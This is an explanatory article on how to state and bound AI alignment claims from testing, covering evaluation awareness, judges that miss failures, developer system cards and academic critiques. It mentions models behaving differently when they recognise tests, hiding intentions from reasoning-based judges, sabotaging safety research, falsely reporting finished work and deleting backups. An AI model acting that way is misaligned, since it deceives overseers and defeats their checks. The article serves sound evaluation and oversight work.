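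Evaluation awareness can make a coverage claim wrong. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure but shows signs of recognising 400 of them as tests. A cautious evaluator could discard those 400, which would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.3% to 0.5%. But the remaining 600 are probably the less dramatic scenarios, so they would provide weaker evidence about dramatic ones. To keep all 1,000, the evaluator needs evidence of what cheema calls *evaluation invariance*, meaning that the model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. A low recognition rate helps, but invariance would let evaluators trust even the tests that the model recognises.

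Missed detections have a similar effect. If the judge catches a share s of real failures, n tests with nothing flagged give an upper limit of about

3/(n × s)

With 100,000 tests and a judge that catches 60% of failures, the limit is 5 per 100,000 instead of 3. If the judge can't recognise a certain kind of failure at all, s is zero and the tests set no limit on how often it occurs. The value of s can also fall with a new model. Judges that rely on a model's written reasoning will catch less deception if future models reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. Evaluators therefore need to remeasure s for each model, using failures that people have confirmed by other means.

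### What developers and their critics say

Anthropic's recent reports distinguish between failures that tests should find easily and those they might not. The *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates severe and pervasive unknown misalignment as very unlikely. For severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it instead claims that the expected harm is low. One limitation it lists is that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

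The distinction makes statistical sense, because random tests reveal a widespread behaviour far more easily than one that appears only in rare contexts, provided the model doesn't hide it and the judge recognises it.

Unlike OpenAI's forecasts, the judgements "low" and "very unlikely" can't be checked against traffic, but evidence can still change them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low previously. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

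Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the company has "not found evidence of" a critical-severity jailbreak, which is a more careful claim than saying that none exists. How reassuring this is depends on factors such as how many people searched, for how long and with what access.

A system card can report accurate details under a headline that is too positive. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, found in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, partly because those results depend on internal testing software. Simula also objects that the card puts a reassuring headline over a result from the UK's AI institute, which found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula found comparable problems in OpenAI's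 documentation for GPT-5.5, and credits Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors in some other areas.

The sevenfold increase is also hard to interpret without knowing the underlying rates and the tasks they were measured on. A rise from 0.1% to 0.7% and a rise from 10% to 70% are both sevenfold, and if the tasks were built to provoke sabotage, neither would measure how often it happens in ordinary research.

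Vishwarupe and colleagues make a more general criticism. They divide claims about alignment into four levels: the trained model, its responses to fixed inputs, its interactions with users, and the whole deployed system. They argue that evidence at one level is enough only for claims at that level.

Their audit of 16 benchmarks found that none scored whether a model helps users check its answers. In a separate experiment, they gave three models four sets of system instructions and collected 180 transcripts. On a scale from 0 to 2, instructions to support checking raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o scored 0.33 under every set of instructions. An evaluator who tested only one of these two models would therefore have been wrong to assume that the instructions had the same effect on the other.

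The experiment is small and measures helpfulness in checking answers, not deception or sabotage, but it supports the main argument. It also undermines one of the paper's rules, that evidence at a lower level sets an upper bound on claims at a higher level. Claude's score rose when the researchers added instructions, so a deployed product can do better than a test of the bare model suggests.

OpenAI's forecasts from single replies predicted many real failure rates fairly well. This is consistent with the paper, because Vishwarupe and colleagues say a deployment claim requires holding the surrounding software and the users roughly constant, and OpenAI's replays did that. The failed forecast for calculator hacking also fits their argument, since the test setup differed from the product.

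The paper also answers the objection that companies already monitor their products. Clicks, return visits and completed tasks show whether a product meets the company's goals, which may not include helping users notice mistakes. Another objection is that only model-level tests allow fair comparisons between laboratories. The paper proposes addressing this by testing every model with the same fixed set of instructions and tools.

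### Wording a claim

Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest a six-part statement to accompany any claim of alignment. The statement gives the level of the claim, the evidence from the model, the evidence from interactions, the surrounding software, the users and oversight, and the exact configurations to which the claim applies. "Not measured" is an acceptable entry. Evaluators could add how they sampled the test contexts, how often the judge misses failures, and when the claim expires.

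The statements below follow that approach for the coding agent, with invented results. The overclaims beside them use the same data.

| Kind of claim | Supported statement | Overclaim |
|---|---|---|
| A rate | "In 100,000 turns drawn at random from the agent's traffic between 1 and 14 November, our judge flagged 12 false reports of finished work (95% interval: 6 to 21). In a separate check, the judge caught 80% of such reports. The sample excludes private company code." | "The agent is honest 99.99% of the time." |
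| A search result | "In 2,000 sessions designed to tempt the agent into deleting backups, we found no deletions. The same search succeeded against 7 of 10 models that we had trained to delete them. We do not know how often users create such situations." | "The agent does not delete backups." |
| A tested domain | "We tested every feasible pair of values of six listed features about 300 times, in English and with simulated tools. We found no failures, so the upper limit for each pair is about 1%, averaged over the other features we tested. More than half of the full combinations remain untested." | "We have tested the agent across its entire operating domain." |

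The honesty figure is the easiest of the three overclaims to mistake for a fact, because the judge flagged only 12 turns in 100,000 and so left 99.99% unflagged. But the figure covers only one form of dishonesty, and it counts single turns, while a developer experiences whole sessions. If turns were independent, a 40-turn session would have about a 0.5% chance of containing a flagged report. Allowing for the reports the judge misses raises that to about 0.6%, or one session in 170.
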